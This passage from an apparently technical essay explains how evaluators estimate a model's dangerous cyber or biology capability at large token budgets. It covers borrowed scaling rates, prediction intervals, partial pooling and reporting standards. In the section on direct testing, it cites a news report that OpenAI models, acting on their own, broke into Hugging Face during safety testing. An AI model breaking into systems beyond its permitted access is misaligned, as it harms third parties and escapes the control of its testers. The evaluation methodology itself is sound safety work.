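For a cyberattack on a network without active defenders, the greater worry is that 0.7 is too low. Agents get quick feedback there, and newer models gain more from extra tokens. The comparison with months of progress gave only lower bounds on $q$, of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so it doesn't rule out a value well above 0.7. An evaluator who borrowed 0.7 would have a precise-looking margin but no evidence that it was large enough. If a security team is defending the network, 0.7 could instead be too high.

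Suppose a novice uses a model to plan laboratory work and has the materials for three experiments. In the earlier example of a project that needs experiments, going from 100 to 1,000 candidates per cycle did not raise the chance of success. The true $q$ over that range is zero, so a margin of 8 is entirely excess caution. Such caution can also do harm, because a developer might withhold a model from legitimate researchers, and people may take the evaluator's next warning less seriously.

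The same project may have a design stage done entirely on a computer, where software checks each candidate and extra tokens help a good deal. A single $q$ for "biology" would be too low for the design stage and too high for the laboratory stage. It is better to assess the two stages separately and to ask whether the laboratory stage limits the whole project.

### Why an average over domains is not enough

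Averaging rates from several domains may not avoid the problem. In an invented example, five domains have $q$ values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, each assumed to be known exactly. Their mean is 0.58 and their standard deviation, $s$, is 0.33. A 95% confidence interval for the average over all domains of this kind runs from 0.17 to 0.99.

But the evaluator needs the value for one new domain, which can differ from the average as much as the first five do. The right interval is a prediction interval, which includes that variation:

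$$\bar q\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac1n}=0.58\pm2.78\times0.33\times\sqrt{1.2}$$

The range for $q$ is about −0.4 to 1.6. For a user with twenty times the tokens, the margin could be as large as 110 times the training compute, or no margin might be needed. A negative $q$ would mean that extra tokens make performance worse, which occasionally happens.

The example already assumes perfect measurements of the five domains, so measuring them more precisely would not narrow the interval. More domains would narrow it, but even with a hundred domains and the same spread, it would still run from about −0.1 to 1.2. That range holds only if the new domain resembles the others as much as they resemble each other, which is doubtful when developers remove data specifically from hazardous domains.

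*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents' scores on nine benchmarks. It separates the part of a model's ability that persists across benchmarks from the part specific to one benchmark, and does not assume that the second part carries over to a new benchmark. Adding tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks, but averaging out the differences between benchmarks requires more benchmarks.

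A small amount of data from the hazardous domain is worth much more than another distant one. Partial pooling combines the two kinds of evidence, giving each a weight according to its precision. If the other domains predict $\bar q$ with a standard error of $\sigma_0$, and a few runs in the domain itself give $\hat q$ with a standard error of $\sigma_1$, the combined estimate is

$$\tilde q=\frac{\bar q/\sigma_0^2+\hat q/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_0^2+1/\sigma_1^2}$$

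In the example, $\sigma_0$ is 0.36. Suppose the runs in the domain suggest a $q$ of 0.2. The table shows the result for a rough measurement and a better one, with margins for a user who has twenty times the tokens. (The last two rows treat the prediction from other domains as a normal distribution, which makes their intervals slightly too narrow.)

| Evidence | Estimate of $q$ | 95% interval | Margin at the estimate | Margin at the 90th percentile |
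|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five other domains | 0.58 | −0.4 to 1.6 | 6 | 30 |
| The same, plus 0.2 ± 0.5 in the domain | 0.45 | −0.1 to 1.0 | 4 | 12 |
| The same, plus 0.2 ± 0.2 in the domain | 0.29 | −0.05 to 0.6 | 2.4 | 5 |

The last column matters when an underestimate does more harm than an overestimate, because the margin should then be above the middle of the interval. If each OOM of shortfall does nine times as much harm as each OOM of excess, the best choice is the 90th percentile. That is a margin of 30 on the evidence from other domains alone, and 5 with the better measurement. The evaluator can compare the extra margin that uncertainty requires with the cost of more runs.

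In the last row, the other domains contribute only 24% of the weight. Most of the improvement comes from the new measurement, and the borrowed values mainly protect against a fluke. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses statistical models of this kind to end an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. Some combinations of model and task give consistent results after a few runs while others need many, so running each the same number of times wastes runs on the consistent ones.

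*Agent Evaluation Reliability* warns that a pooled statistical model will produce an estimate even where no data connect two groups of results, but the estimate then comes from the model's assumptions rather than from evidence. To connect the groups, the evaluator should run some of the same AI models, with the same tools and budgets, in both the hazardous domain and the domains that supply the borrowed rates.

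Outsiders can often measure only the inference slope, but they can still use it to bound $q$. Suppose ten times the tokens adds at most 0.3 log-odds in the hazardous domain, and ten times the training compute adds between 0.6 and 1.8 in other domains. Then $q$ is at most 0.5, and the margin for twenty times the tokens is at most 4.5. These bounds fail if the training slope is lower in the hazardous domain than in all the others. The developer would know whether that is likely, because it knows which data it removed.

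### Choosing among the options

The best option is to test the model at the user's budget. This gives a score on the hazardous tasks themselves, which is usually all that a release decision requires. Such testing is often affordable for cyber tasks. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks with a 50-million-token limit cost about $3,600.

AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model keeps reaching harder tasks as the budget grows. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A budget that few people can afford this year may also be affordable to many next year, and nobody can recall an open model's weights once they are released.

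Direct testing isn't always possible. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are rising sharply and that some testers get far less time with models before release than they used to. It also reports that OpenAI's models, acting on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026. A long cyber test therefore needs secure containment as well as money.

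Testing at even part of the user's token budget reduces the dependence on a borrowed rate. If a user has 500 million tokens, the gap between the tested budget and the user's is 2.3 OOM if the evaluator stopped at 2.5 million, and 1 OOM if the evaluator went to 50 million. An error of 0.5 in $q$ would make the margin wrong by a factor of 14 in the first case and 3 in the second. AISI is developing ways to forecast performance at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets. A forecast from the model's own curve needs no training slope, though it can miss a ceiling just beyond the tested range.

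Measuring a rate in the domain is the next best choice, and the best one if a rule or a safety plan refers to training compute. A developer might want to know how much larger it can make its next model before having to repeat the tests. Measuring the rate requires a model ladder and tasks that the ladder's models sometimes solve.

When an evaluator cannot measure a rate, borrowing one is defensible if the source task resembles the hazardous task in the ways that affect the rate. The user should be about equally able to recognise a right answer in both tasks, and the model should have similar tools and a similar need for facts it may lack. The tokens should go to the same use, whether longer runs or more attempts. Software repair with unit tests is a reasonable source for CTF challenges but a poor one for laboratory work. The budgets should fall within the range where the source rate was measured,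 and the models should be of similar strength. Even then, the evaluator should use a wide interval and set the margin near its upper end. A borrowed rate also needs an expiry date, since a better verifier or a new search tool can suddenly make the inference slope steeper.

If no source task is similar enough to the target task, the evaluator should decline to state a margin. The evaluator should also decline when more training has no measurable effect, because $q$ then has no upper limit, and when a fixed number of experiments caps the chance of success. Declining to state a margin doesn't mean the margin is zero. The evaluator can still report the score at the largest tested budget, whether the score was still rising there, and what prevented a longer test.

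### What a report should disclose

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets, describe the test conditions in full, and compare generations of models at matching budgets. Results at low budgets show what people with few resources could do, and results at high budgets show what a well-funded group could do. They also recommend distinguishing cases where more tokens let a model solve new tasks from cases where more tokens make it more reliable on the same tasks. The first matters more for a hazardous task that nobody could previously automate.

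The budget needs a precise unit. A limit on output tokens per answer, as in Meta's tests, can't be compared with AISI's limit on all the tokens in an attempt. Cached input can easily cause confusion, because an agent rereads its history at every step and most of that text is already in memory. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave agents a target of 100 million tokens per task, counts cached tokens. According to the paper, leaving them out would shift a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape.

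The slope would then stay the same, but the gap between two budgets could be badly wrong. Suppose 90% of an agent's tokens are cached, and an evaluator sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens that excludes cached ones but assumes an attacker's budget of 50 million that includes them. The evaluator will calculate that the attacker's budget is 20 times larger, when it is really only twice as large. With a $q$ of 0.7, the margin comes out as 8 instead of 1.6.

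Readers also need the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success, the tools, any feedback during the run, the share of refusals, and the date if the budget is in money. For a borrowed rate, the report should name the source task and give its unit, its range, the reasons for thinking the tasks are alike, and the direction in which the rate is most likely to be wrong. An evaluator can publish all of this without revealing the hazardous tasks. An entry for an invented cyber test might read:

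> The model solved 46% of 71 tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, including cached input. It had a command line but no internet access, and it was told immediately whether a flag was correct. It refused no tasks. At the token limit, its score was still rising by 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so 46% is a lower bound. For budgets of up to 500 million tokens, we borrowed a $q$ of 0.4 to 1.2 from software-repair tasks with the same tools and feedback. With 500 million tokens, the model should therefore perform like a model trained with 2.5 to 16 times as much compute and given 50 million tokens. The true value is more likely to be above this range than below it. We give no margin for larger budgets or for networks with active defenders.
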